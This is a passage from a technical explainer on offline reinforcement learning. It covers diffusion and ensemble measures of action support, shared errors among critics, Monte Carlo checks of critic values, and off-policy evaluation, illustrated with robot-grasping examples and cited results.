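Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use a diffusion model instead. They add random noise of size σ to the action, let the model remove it in one step, and measure how far the result is from the original:

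E(s, a) = ‖a − D(a + σε, σ, s)‖,

where D is the denoising network and ε is standard Gaussian noise. Their threshold is a percentile of the errors on the training data, between the 60th and the 99th depending on the dataset. The detector therefore flags between 1% and 40% of the recorded actions by design.

The score depends heavily on σ, which the method draws at random between 0.02 and 80. Suppose the demonstrators' elbow torques are normally distributed around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that 0.4 is a typical torque and 0.9 is an untried one. With σ = 0.5, a perfect denoiser moves the untried torque almost to 0.4, so its error is about 0.48, compared with about 0.02 for the typical torque. With σ = 0.02, the denoiser barely changes either torque, and both errors are around 0.02.

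Very large noise causes a worse problem when there are two good routes. Suppose the recorded sideways commands are −0.5, which carries the mug to the left of a lamp, and 0.5, which carries it to the right, while 0 drives it into the lamp. With σ = 0.2, the denoiser usually moves 0 close to one of the recorded commands, giving an error of nearly 0.5, and leaves the recorded commands almost unchanged. With σ = 80, the noise hides the original command, so the denoiser returns the average of the recorded commands, 0, for every input. The command that hits the lamp then has an error near zero, and the two safe commands have errors of 0.5. An analyst should average the score over many draws at moderate noise levels and use the same draws for every action.

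Wang and colleagues note that several kinds of generative model often give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data, so likelihood under a behaviour model may fail to identify unsupported actions. The reconstruction error they use instead had a correlation of 0.97 with the true negative log-likelihood for 10,000 points in an artificial problem with four Gaussian clusters. On a HalfCheetah dataset, where the true likelihood is unknown, its correlation with an autoencoder's estimate was 0.78.

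They also tested the detector on 5,000 recorded actions and noisy copies of them, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. It flagged 0.9% of the recorded actions, 58% of the copies with noise of 0.5, 97% of those with noise of 1 and all of those with noise of 5. If each torque can range from −1 to 1, noise of 0.5 is a quarter of the range, yet the detector missed 42% of those copies. Noise of 5 would put most torques outside the limits, so those copies should be easy to detect. The smaller perturbations that fill most value maps would probably be harder to detect than any of these.

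### Disagreement between critics

Deng and colleagues train M critics and measure uncertainty as the standard deviation of their estimates:

u(s, a) = std( Q₁(s, a), …, Q_M(s, a) ).

The critics should agree where the data determine the value and differ elsewhere, because they started from different weights. Each critic has its own target, r + γQ̄ᵢ(s′, a′) − βu(s, a), so high uncertainty u(s, a) lowers the value.

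The theory behind this penalty requires the uncertainty to be large enough to cover, with high probability, the error that limited data cause in a Bellman update. The standard deviation across neural networks' predictions isn't guaranteed to be that large. Deng and colleagues warn that this estimate is unstable early in training, so they initially keep the policy close to the recorded actions. An analyst should likewise distrust disagreement measured at an early checkpoint.

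Many systems use the lowest estimate instead. If the N estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the lowest would average

μ − c(N)σ,

as *UNIQ* (2026) sets out. The factor c(N) is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.5 for ten and 1.9 for 20, so each further critic adds less caution. A map coloured by the lowest estimate has already subtracted a disagreement penalty.

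Neither measure detects an error that all the critics share. Write each estimate as the true value plus a common error b and an individual error eᵢ. An identity in *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus control, makes the consequence plain:

lowest − truth = (mean − truth) − (mean − lowest).

The common error b appears in the first bracket but cancels in the second, which contains the disagreement between critics. If the common error is typically about 1 and the individual errors about 0.2, the critics differ by about 0.2 but are wrong by about 1. Adding critics only measures their disagreement more precisely.

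### How critics come to share an error

One cause is a shared target, as in *GEM* (2026), which fits all the outputs of its ensemble to the same target. In the earlier example, the state always returns to itself and has a true value of 100, and one untried action has an estimate slightly higher than the recorded action's. Suppose the excess is 0.3% in one critic, 0.5% in a second and 0.7% in a third.

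| Training target | Estimates for the recorded action | Estimates for the untried action |
|---|---|---|
| Each critic's own estimate | 142, 198 and 326 | 143, 199 and 328 |
| The average of the three | 198, 198 and 198 | 198.6, 199.0 and 199.4 |
| The lowest of the three | 142, 142 and 142 | 142.7, 143.0 and 143.2 |

Critics trained on separate targets accumulate errors separately, so their estimates end up far apart, whereas critics trained on a shared target differ by less than 1 even though every estimate is at least 42 too high. Separate targets reveal the problem here but do not fix it, since even the lowest of the three estimates is well above 100.

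Gupta and colleagues give their five critics separate targets during offline training to preserve the differences between them. When the robot starts practising online, they switch to a shared target, which is the average minus half the standard deviation. Partly because of this shared target, an analyst who inspects such critics after online training should expect them to disagree less than before.

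Shared architecture and training data are another cause. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Distribution Guided Q-Learning*, object that ensembles often lack diversity and may need tens or hundreds of critics. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that methods based on the lowest estimate often need a large ensemble.

EDAC, an ensemble method from 2021, adds a loss term that discourages critics from having the same slope with respect to the action. According to *UNIQ*, this term makes disagreement between critics a more reliable sign of out-of-distribution actions. But the amount of disagreement then depends partly on the term's weight, so an analyst can't use that amount directly as an estimate of the error.

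Wang and colleagues recently reported misleading agreement among networks that predict the next state. They simulated an agent that moves along a line in steps of at most 1, and made two datasets of 500,000 transitions each by adding noise of up to 0.05 or up to 0.5 to the best step. Five networks with the same architecture often agreed about steps that were absent from the data, so disagreement failed to flag those steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a confusion between missing data and random outcomes. A simpler explanation is that the networks agreed because their predictions were correct. The next position is just the current position plus the step, and networks can extrapolate such a linear function correctly.

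The same ambiguity arose when Wang and colleagues used five such models to filter actions on HalfCheetah. They distrusted a prediction if the models disagreed more than they did on 99% of the data. The filter removed fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that either the models generalise reasonably well to moderately unfamiliar actions or five models are too few to reveal the errors, and agreement among the models is compatible with both explanations.

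### The spread of a learned return distribution

QDQ, a method by Zhang and colleagues, estimates an action's uncertainty without an ensemble of critics. It first computes returns over stretches of the recorded trajectories, then trains a generative model to turn random noise into plausible returns for a given state and action. The action's uncertainty, H, is the standard deviation of n returns sampled from this model.

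The spread of the generative model's predicted returns can reflect random outcomes as well as a lack of data. Suppose a grip appears a thousand times in the data and succeeds half of the time, with a return of 0.8 for a success and 0 for a failure. The returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, even though their average, also 0.4, is known very precisely. For an untried grip, the model has to extrapolate, just as a critic does, and may produce a narrow range of wrong returns. The width of the spread therefore doesn't establish whether the data support a value.

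QDQ flags the most uncertain of the actions the learned policy takes, using a quantile as the threshold. Because the threshold is relative, most of the policy's actions can go unflagged even if they all lie outside the data. For flagged actions, the method uses Q / H, the value divided by its uncertainty, in a pessimistic target. As printed, this formula lowers a positive value only if H is greater than 1. Returns for the mug lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and dividing by it would at least double a positive value. The formula makes more sense for tasks with large returns. On nine datasets for simulated robots, QDQ averaged 94.2 and EDAC 93.5, so the policies were good, but these scores don't show whether H identified the false values.

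### The highest values, farthest from the data

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* reports value, distance and success rates together for 20 simulated manipulation tasks with five-step action chunks.

Three methods steer a flow policy with the slope of an IQL critic, but they take that slope in different places. QFQL takes it at the unfinished, noisy action, which is unlike anything in the critic's training data. QGF, the paper's own method, first makes a quick estimate of the finished action and takes the slope there. BPTT runs the whole denoising process and works backwards through it to find the slope. Best-of-N sampling, included for reference, generates several ordinary actions and picks the one with the highest value.

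Averaged over the 20 tasks, QFQL's final actions had the highest Q-values, above even those of best-of-N. To find out why, the researchers took 256 observations and critics from four training runs, and measured how far each method's actions lay from the best-of-N action and from the nearest action in the dataset. QFQL's actions were the farthest away by both measures. The success rates, from ten training runs, did not match the high values:

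| Task group (five tasks each) | QFQL | QGF | BPTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, three blocks | 50.3% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Cube, four blocks | 3.9% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 33.9% | 47.6% | 18.3% |
| Scene | 86.9% | 87.0% | 68.3% |
| Average | 43.8% | 52.9% | 38.9% |

If the critic had ranked the two methods' actions correctly, QFQL should have done better than QGF. Instead, QFQL succeeded 9 percentage points less often, which is good evidence that the critic overrated many of its actions. The researchers call QFQL's performance poor, but it came third among the seven methods that steer or improve the policy at test time.

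An action's distance from the data is not a reliable measure of its quality. BPTT's actions had lower Q-values than QFQL's and were closer to the data, yet they succeeded less often on average. In the Scene tasks, QFQL and QGF were equally successful. The Q-values and distances are averages over all 20 tasks, so we can't tell from them whether QFQL's actions in Scene were close to the data or far from it but still good. On the easiest of five harder groups of tasks, where the robot had to reach a specified goal, QFQL did better than QGF.

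If the search for the nearest recorded action covered all states, the second distance would also make some actions look too well supported. For example, closing the gripper is common in the dataset but may never have been recorded in the current state.

### Labels for good and bad untried actions

Wang and colleagues go beyond detecting unfamiliar actions and try to separate beneficial ones from detrimental ones. When their detector flags an action that the learned policy has chosen, a model predicts the state to which it leads. The software also draws ten actions from the behaviour model, picks the one with the highest Q-value and predicts its next state. The flagged action counts as beneficial if it meets two conditions:

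- the predicted next state is familiar, according to a second diffusion model trained on states;
- a learned value function V rates that state at least as highly as the one that follows the best behaviour action.

All other flagged actions count as detrimental. The critic's loss then pulls the values of detrimental actions towards the lowest possible return, R_min / (1 − γ), and those of beneficial actions towards

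0.9 ( Q(s, a*) + V(s′) − V(s*) ),

where a* is the best behaviour action, s* is its predicted next state and s′ is the flagged action's.

Suppose the best recorded grip on the mug has a Q-value of 0.6 and a predicted next-state value of 0.6. If the models predict a next-state value of 0.8 for the rim grip and 0.1 for the base grip, the loss pulls the rim grip's Q-value towards 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.8 − 0.6) = 0.72 and the base grip's towards 0. The rim grip's target is still 0.72 if the prediction is wrong and a mug held by the rim slips.

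To check the labels, Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 states, let the policy choose an action in each, and plotted the state–action pairs in two dimensions with t-SNE. They coloured each point by its Q-value and plotted the distribution of values for each label. Beneficial actions had clearly higher values and detrimental actions had low ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the beneficial label identifies regions where the critic consistently predicts higher returns.

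The training loss alone would produce this pattern. The software assigns the labels using learned values, trains the critic to give the two groups different values, and colours the map with that critic. If it had assigned the labels at random and kept them fixed, the same loss would still have pushed the critic's values for the two groups apart. The paper's upper bound on the critic's values has a similar limitation, because it contains the learned difference V(s′) − V(s*). The bound limits the critic's output, but the true return may be lower.

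The labels are only partly circular, because the value function V learns from recorded transitions without using Q, and the familiarity test keeps V away from the least familiar states. If both V and the next-state model are accurate, a beneficial label gives information about an untried action. The final scores suggest that the labels helped a little. Over nine datasets, the full method averaged 93.2, compared with 91.6 for a version that penalised every flagged action. Performance fell when the next-state models were poorly trained, and on one HalfCheetah dataset it could drop below that of the version without labels.

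### Four actions in one state

Suppose an analyst inspects four ways of grasping the mug. Five critics supply the values, and the distances use suitable scales. Of the recorded actions the analyst held out, 99% had a distance below 0.30 and a disagreement below 0.08. The last column contains the true returns, which the analyst doesn't know.

| Action | Average value | Distance | Disagreement | True return |
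|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handle grip | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Slightly wider handle grip | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Rim grip | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Grasp at full torque | 0.85 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

No value exceeds 1, so the bound rules out none of them. Distance flags both the rim grip and the full-torque grasp, although one is excellent and the other useless. Disagreement among the five critics flags only the rim grip, whose value is exactly right. It misses the full-torque grasp because all five critics extrapolate the same slope to the torque limit and so give similar wrong values.

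Gupta and colleagues subtract half the disagreement from the average, which still ranks the full-torque grasp highest, at about 0.84. A more cautious analyst might accept only actions that pass both tests and then choose the one with the highest value. That rule selects the wider handle grip, which is close to the data but misses the handle.

The distances correctly show that the dataset has comparable recordings for the two handle grips and none for the other two actions. But if the rim grip returned 0.05 and the full-torque grasp returned 0.80, the critics, the dataset and every score in the table would be the same.

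## What does trying the actions reveal?

A few attempts would distinguish the rim grip, which puts the mug on the shelf, from the full-torque grasp, which nearly always fails. In a simulator, an analyst can return to the same moment as often as necessary and test each action on a value map from there:

1. Save the simulator's complete state at s.
2. Restore that state and carry out one action a from the map.
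3. Let a stated policy π choose all later actions until the attempt ends, and add up the discounted rewards.
4. Repeat the last two steps n times and average the returns.

The average, G(s, a), is a *Monte Carlo return*. It estimates the action's true value without using the critic, so Q(s, a) − G(s, a) measures the critic's error, apart from chance variation in the n attempts. Colouring the map by this difference shows where the critic is wrong.

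Restoring the state takes more than a camera image, which doesn't show how fast the joints are moving or how firmly the fingers are pressing on the mug. Both affect what happens next. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) studies what to do when software has to guess these hidden quantities before each restart. It finds that choosing a guessing method based on observations can give degenerate results with the most natural way of running the simulator forward. An analyst can avoid guessing by saving the complete state.

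### The policy that finishes the attempt

The policy in step 3 must be the one whose value the critic estimates. Suppose a critic learned the value of actions under an early, clumsy policy and correctly gives the rim grip a value of 0.3. If the analyst lets a newer policy finish the attempts, the average return might be 0.8, and the critic would seem to underestimate the grip by 0.5.

The policy to follow after the tried action depends on the critic's training target. TD3's critic estimates the value of following its current actor. A critic that bootstraps from the recorded next action estimates the value of the behaviour policy, so the analyst has to use a behaviour model in place of the demonstrators. An IQL critic's targets lean towards the best recorded actions, so it doesn't correspond exactly to any policy, and an analyst can only report its error relative to a named one.

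The rewards and the discount factor must match too. An arm that always shelves the mug 50 steps from now has a success rate of 100%, but with γ = 0.99 its return is 0.61.

*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), a study of building ventilation, reports this test on a TD3 critic. The researchers applied each candidate action for one interval, then let the frozen TD3 actor control the system to the end with the same future disturbances. One run per action was enough because the simulator was deterministic. The critic's highest-rated candidate was the best one in five of ten test states, and the researchers decided to grade actions by direct runs instead. With so few states, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The measured returns also apply only to that actor and those disturbances, and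 the order of two actions might reverse under a better actor.

### Bias, rank correlation and regret

For M actions in one state, an analyst can summarise the comparison in several ways:

- *Bias* is the average of Q(s, a) − G(s, a). It is positive if the critic overestimates on average.
- *Rank correlation* measures whether the critic puts the actions in the right order. Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (M(M² − 1)), where d is the difference between an action's rank by Q and its rank by G. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.
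- *Regret* is the return lost by choosing the critic's favourite: the highest G among the actions minus the G of the action with the highest Q. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, uses this definition with exact values in place of G.

The four grasps in the earlier table have estimates of 0.60, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.85 and true returns of 0.60, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05. The critic's bias is 0.33, its rank correlation is −0.4 and its regret is 0.75. Without the full-torque grasp, the rim grip would have the highest estimate and the regret would be zero.

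A critic can do well on one measure and badly on another. If every estimate is 0.5 too high, the bias is 0.5, but the ranking is perfect and the regret is zero. If a critic instead puts the worst of 1,000 actions first and ranks the other 999 in the correct order, its rank correlation is still 0.994, but a robot that chooses the top-ranked action will take the worst one.

Singh calculated regret in a problem with known values. An agent moves across a flat plane from s to s + a, and the move's value is minus the remaining distance to a goal. The recorded actions and the best action for every goal lay inside a disk of radius 0.4, but some of the 256 candidates lay outside it. A critic trained with temporal differences had an average regret of 0.08 and chose an action outside the disk 1% of the time. A *contrastive* critic, which learns to tell goals that the agent later reached from unrelated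 ones, chose an action outside the disk 94% of the time. Its regret was 0.98, compared with 0.57 for a random choice. In eight simulated robot tasks, contrastive critics were nearly perfect at recognising the right goals, so success at the training task didn't guarantee that a critic ranked actions usefully.

In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) compared the critics of four offline methods with a reference ranking on nine robot datasets and found rank correlations of only −0.06 to 0.16. Some of the best policies had critics with correlations near zero. However, the reference ranking came from an agent trained online rather than from measured returns. That agent's estimates may be wrong, and they are for a different policy from the ones the offline critics were evaluating.

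### Comparisons along a policy's own path

Older comparisons didn't restore any states. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues plotted the negative returns of their HalfCheetah agent beside its enormous positive Q-values. The difference in sign was enough to show that the critic was wrong, but not which actions it overrated.

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, made a more detailed comparison on a simulated walker. They ran each policy for 50 episodes and calculated the critic's error at each step by subtracting the return that followed from the critic's estimate. They reported how often the error was positive and how large the positive and negative errors were. Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, had a large overestimation bias, and another method, BRAC, had a large underestimation bias.

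Comparing the critic's values with observed returns requires few episodes, because each episode provides a comparison for every step. But it tests only actions that the policy takes, and each comparison uses a single return. If a grip succeeds half of the time and the critic correctly values it at 0.5, about half of the attempts will fail and make that value look like an overestimate. Repeating the attempt from the same restored state and averaging the returns reduces this error.

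### A map coloured by measured returns

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) colours a map of actions by Monte Carlo returns instead of a critic's estimates. It examines why robot policies that generate actions from random noise sometimes outperform policies that predict one action directly. A popular explanation is that the generative policies can represent several distinct good actions in the same state.

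They looked for such actions in states where several seemed likely. In Push-T, they placed the robot where it could push the T-shaped block equally well from the left or the right. In Kitchen, the robot could start with any of several subtasks. In Tool-Hang, the robot was about to make a precise insertion, where human demonstrators pause for varying lengths of time.

Pan and colleagues selected 100 ambiguous states from a dataset. In each state, they sampled N actions from a flow policy, executed each one, and had the same policy finish the task several times. They used this policy because they had the demonstrators' actions but not the demonstrators' policy. They set γ to 1 and rewarded only the final result, so the Kitchen and Tool-Hang values are success rates. The paper doesn't give numbers for N or the attempts per action.

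The sampled actions formed single clusters rather than separate groups. In Push-T, all the planned movements went to the same side. On the t-SNE maps for Kitchen and Tool-Hang, the actions with the highest returns were spread evenly among the others.

These colours can't be circular in the way a critic's can, but they may be noisy. The flow policy succeeded in about 80% of Tool-Hang attempts. At that rate, with ten attempts per action, chance alone would give the measured success rates a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which could hide a real pattern. t-SNE may also distort the positions.

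Pan and colleagues got better evidence from a simpler experiment, in which they averaged 64 sampled actions and had the robot execute the average. The robot's success rate was 0.95 versus 0.97 for ordinary samples in Push-T, 0.97 versus 0.99 in Kitchen, and 0.76 versus 0.80 in Tool-Hang. If the good actions had been split between two sides of an obstacle, the average should often have sent the robot into it. However, all the actions came from the policy, so neither experiment tests actions far from the data.

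### Thirty-two futures from each of 404 states

Jeong and colleagues restored many more states, but to measure movement rather than value. They ran the robot model OpenVLA-OFT on a task of putting two mugs on two plates, from 50 starting layouts. They saved the simulator state every 16 steps and returned to 404 of the saved states. From each one, they executed the policy's own eight-step action chunk and 31 smooth perturbations of it, and recorded where the mugs and the gripper ended up. Predictions that let a chunk's effect depend on the state explained 90% to 98% of the variation in how the mugs moved, compared with 80% to 95% for predictions that assumed the same effect in every state.

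The same design would make a good test of a critic. The analyst would let the policy finish the task instead of stopping after eight steps, and record the return. This policy is deterministic, so in a deterministic simulator each of the 404 × 32 = 12,928 chunks would need only one continuation. The analyst could then calculate the critic's bias, rank correlation and regret in every state and see how much they vary during the task.

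Each result would be a single success or failure, which a slightly different mug position might reverse. Averaging results over similar states would be more informative. The 31 perturbations also stay near the policy's chunk, so finding false peaks farther away would require additional samples.

### How many attempts does each action need?

When the policy or the environment is random, each action needs repeated attempts. Suppose one grip succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. With n attempts of each, the standard error of the measured difference is

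√( (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n ) = 0.7 / √n.

The true difference of 0.1 equals two standard errors when n is 196, or about 200 attempts per action. A map of 1,000 actions would then need 200,000 attempts, which would take a real arm 69 days without a break at 30 seconds per attempt. Even with 200 attempts per action, the measured difference between the two grips would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that share to 80% takes roughly 400 attempts per action.

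The highest success rate on a measured map also tends to be an overestimate, because chance raises some of the measurements. If all 1,000 actions really succeeded half of the time, the highest measured rate after 200 attempts each would average around 61%. The analyst should therefore test the actions with the highest rates again, using new attempts.

In a simulator, using the same random numbers for both actions can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to compare them. If the better grip succeeded in every case where the worse one did, the difference in their success rates would reach two standard errors after 36 attempts of each.

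Large errors also take far fewer attempts to find. If a grip succeeds 90% of the time, as the critic's estimate implies, the chance of at most one success in five attempts is less than 1 in 2,000. So five attempts may be enough to expose a serious false peak.

At the other extreme, differences in return can be tiny because the follow-up policy makes up for a poor action. Singh restored states in a simulated maze, executed the action each critic chose from 64 candidates, and let the same policy finish. The temporal-difference critic's ranking correlated with a reference ensemble of value networks at 0.90, and the contrastive critic's at 0.41. Yet the temporal-difference critic's choices improved on a random candidate's return by only 0.012 and the contrastive critic's by 0.007, and the difference between them was too small to be conclusive. Using the same follow-up policy for every critic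 makes this comparison of choices fair, but the comparison measures a critic's bias only if that policy is the one the critic evaluates.

### Choosing which actions to try

An analyst who can't afford to test every action can divide the map by value and support score, then sample from each part:

| Group | What attempts may uncover |
|---|---|
| High value, well supported | Values inflated by bootstrapping, and near misses such as the wider handle grip |
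| High value, poorly supported | False peaks, and real improvements on the demonstrations |
| Low value, well supported | Recorded actions that the critic underrates |
| Low value, poorly supported | Good actions hidden by a training penalty |

An analyst can estimate a group's average success rate more precisely by trying many actions once each than by trying a few actions many times. One attempt at each of 200 randomly chosen actions gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Four groups then require 800 attempts instead of 200,000, and comparing them shows whether the critic's errors are concentrated in one group, such as unsupported actions with high values. To estimate the average over the whole map, the analyst weights each group's success rate by the group's share of the actions.

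Group averages can hide a single false peak, so the analyst should try each of the critic's highest-valued actions several times. The analyst should also test some low-valued actions, even when trials are limited. Otherwise, a conservative critic that gives the excellent rim grip a value of 0.2 will look accurate because nobody has tested its low estimates.

### Good actions outside the data

Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that unsupported actions are sometimes worth trying. Their policy chooses a short code, which a network trained on the dataset turns into an action like the recorded ones. An optional last layer can then change each number in the action by up to ε. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the scores below are on the usual benchmark scale:

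| Largest change ε | Walker, medium | Hopper, medium | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 66.9 | 17.5 | 42.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.2 | 62.1 | 2.5 | 42.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 39.2 | 2.1 | 40.4 | 13.3 |

A change of up to 0.1 raised the walker's score by half but cut Hopper's score on its medium dataset by half. On Hopper's random dataset, where the recorded actions were poor, even the largest changes helped a little. No single distance threshold would have suited all four datasets. These scores are only indirect evidence about individual unsupported actions, because they measure whole policies, averaged over three training runs, and some of the smaller changes may have stayed within the normal variation of the data.

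In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained critics separately, then derived policies from them in different ways. One method imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values, so it stays inside the convex hull of the data. Another follows the critic's slope while also imitating the data, which lets it go somewhat beyond the hull. With the same kind of IQL critic, the second method scored 191 to the first's 99 on a walker task, and 101 to 71 on a cheetah task. It did better or about as well in 15 of 16 settings.

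Going beyond the data isn't the only possible reason. The imitation method also relies heavily on a few highly weighted examples, and it overfitted when data were scarce. A second experiment of theirs isolates the effect of the action better. They left a trained policy and critic unchanged and moved each action a small step up the critic's slope just before executing it:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a)

This improved the results in many of eight tasks, so the slopes there must often have pointed towards better actions. However, Park and colleagues didn't measure whether the adjusted actions were outside the data. The size and starting point of the step probably matter, since steering with slopes taken at unfinished, noisy actions led to the overrated actions described earlier.

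Fu and colleagues found that taking risks can both help and hurt the same policy. They had five agents choose an action in each of many HalfCheetah states and used the online agent to rank the choices. COMBO, which also trains on transitions generated by a model, made the best choice in 41% of states and the worst in 33%. Its average score alone would not show how often it did either.

### When nobody can try the action

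In medicine, trying an action because it looks bright on a map may be dangerous or unethical. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates how well a policy would do using records of what other people or policies did. One approach gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often:

w = π(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

Suppose doctors gave a low dose to 90% of similar patients and a high dose to 10%. To evaluate a policy that always gives the high dose, the analyst counts each high-dose patient ten times (1/0.1) and ignores the rest. The analyst can't use these records to evaluate a still higher dose that no doctor gave, because that would mean dividing by zero. This is another form of the support problem, since the method only works for actions that appear in the data.

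The weights multiply over several decisions. Ten decisions with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 1,024, so a few patients can dominate the estimate. The estimate can also be wrong if doctors gave the high dose to sicker patients for reasons they didn't record.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the weights by training a new critic for one fixed policy, which chooses the next action a′ in each target. If a′ is absent from the data, the new critic has to extrapolate, as the old one did. Agreement between the two critics is therefore weak evidence about the value of an action missing from the data.

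It is also tempting to judge a critic by its *Bellman error*, the difference between its estimate and the expected target. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why this fails. Write Δ for the critic's true error. The Bellman error is then

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)],

so errors in the same direction cancel. If every estimate is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 1. Estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also have an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although they are a hundred times more accurate.

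When the dataset is missing transitions, a critic can have no Bellman error on it and still be wrong by any amount. Suppose there are two states in which every reward is zero, so all true values are zero, and the dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that estimates 99 for the first state and 100 for the second has no Bellman error on the dataset, because 0.99 × 100 = 99. Multiplying both estimates by a million would leave the error at zero.

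Fujimoto and colleagues observed the problem in simulated robots too. They evaluated expert policies using data from noisier versions of the same policies, and compared fitted Q-evaluation with a method that minimises the Bellman error directly. The results below are for the least noisy of these datasets. The value error is the average absolute error as a fraction of the average true value:

| Robot | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
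|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 3.50 | 0.47 | 17.56 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |

The critic with the lower Bellman error was the less accurate one every time. However, fitted Q-evaluation's value error rose to 0.40 on Hopper with one of the noisier datasets.

The Bellman error is more useful when the data come from the policy under evaluation, where it correlated strongly with the value error among critics trained by the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues show that every possible metric fails in some cases when the dataset is incomplete and comes from another policy. Any estimate for a dose that no doctor has given depends on an assumption about how the effect changes with the dose, and only pharmacology or a controlled trial can support that assumption.
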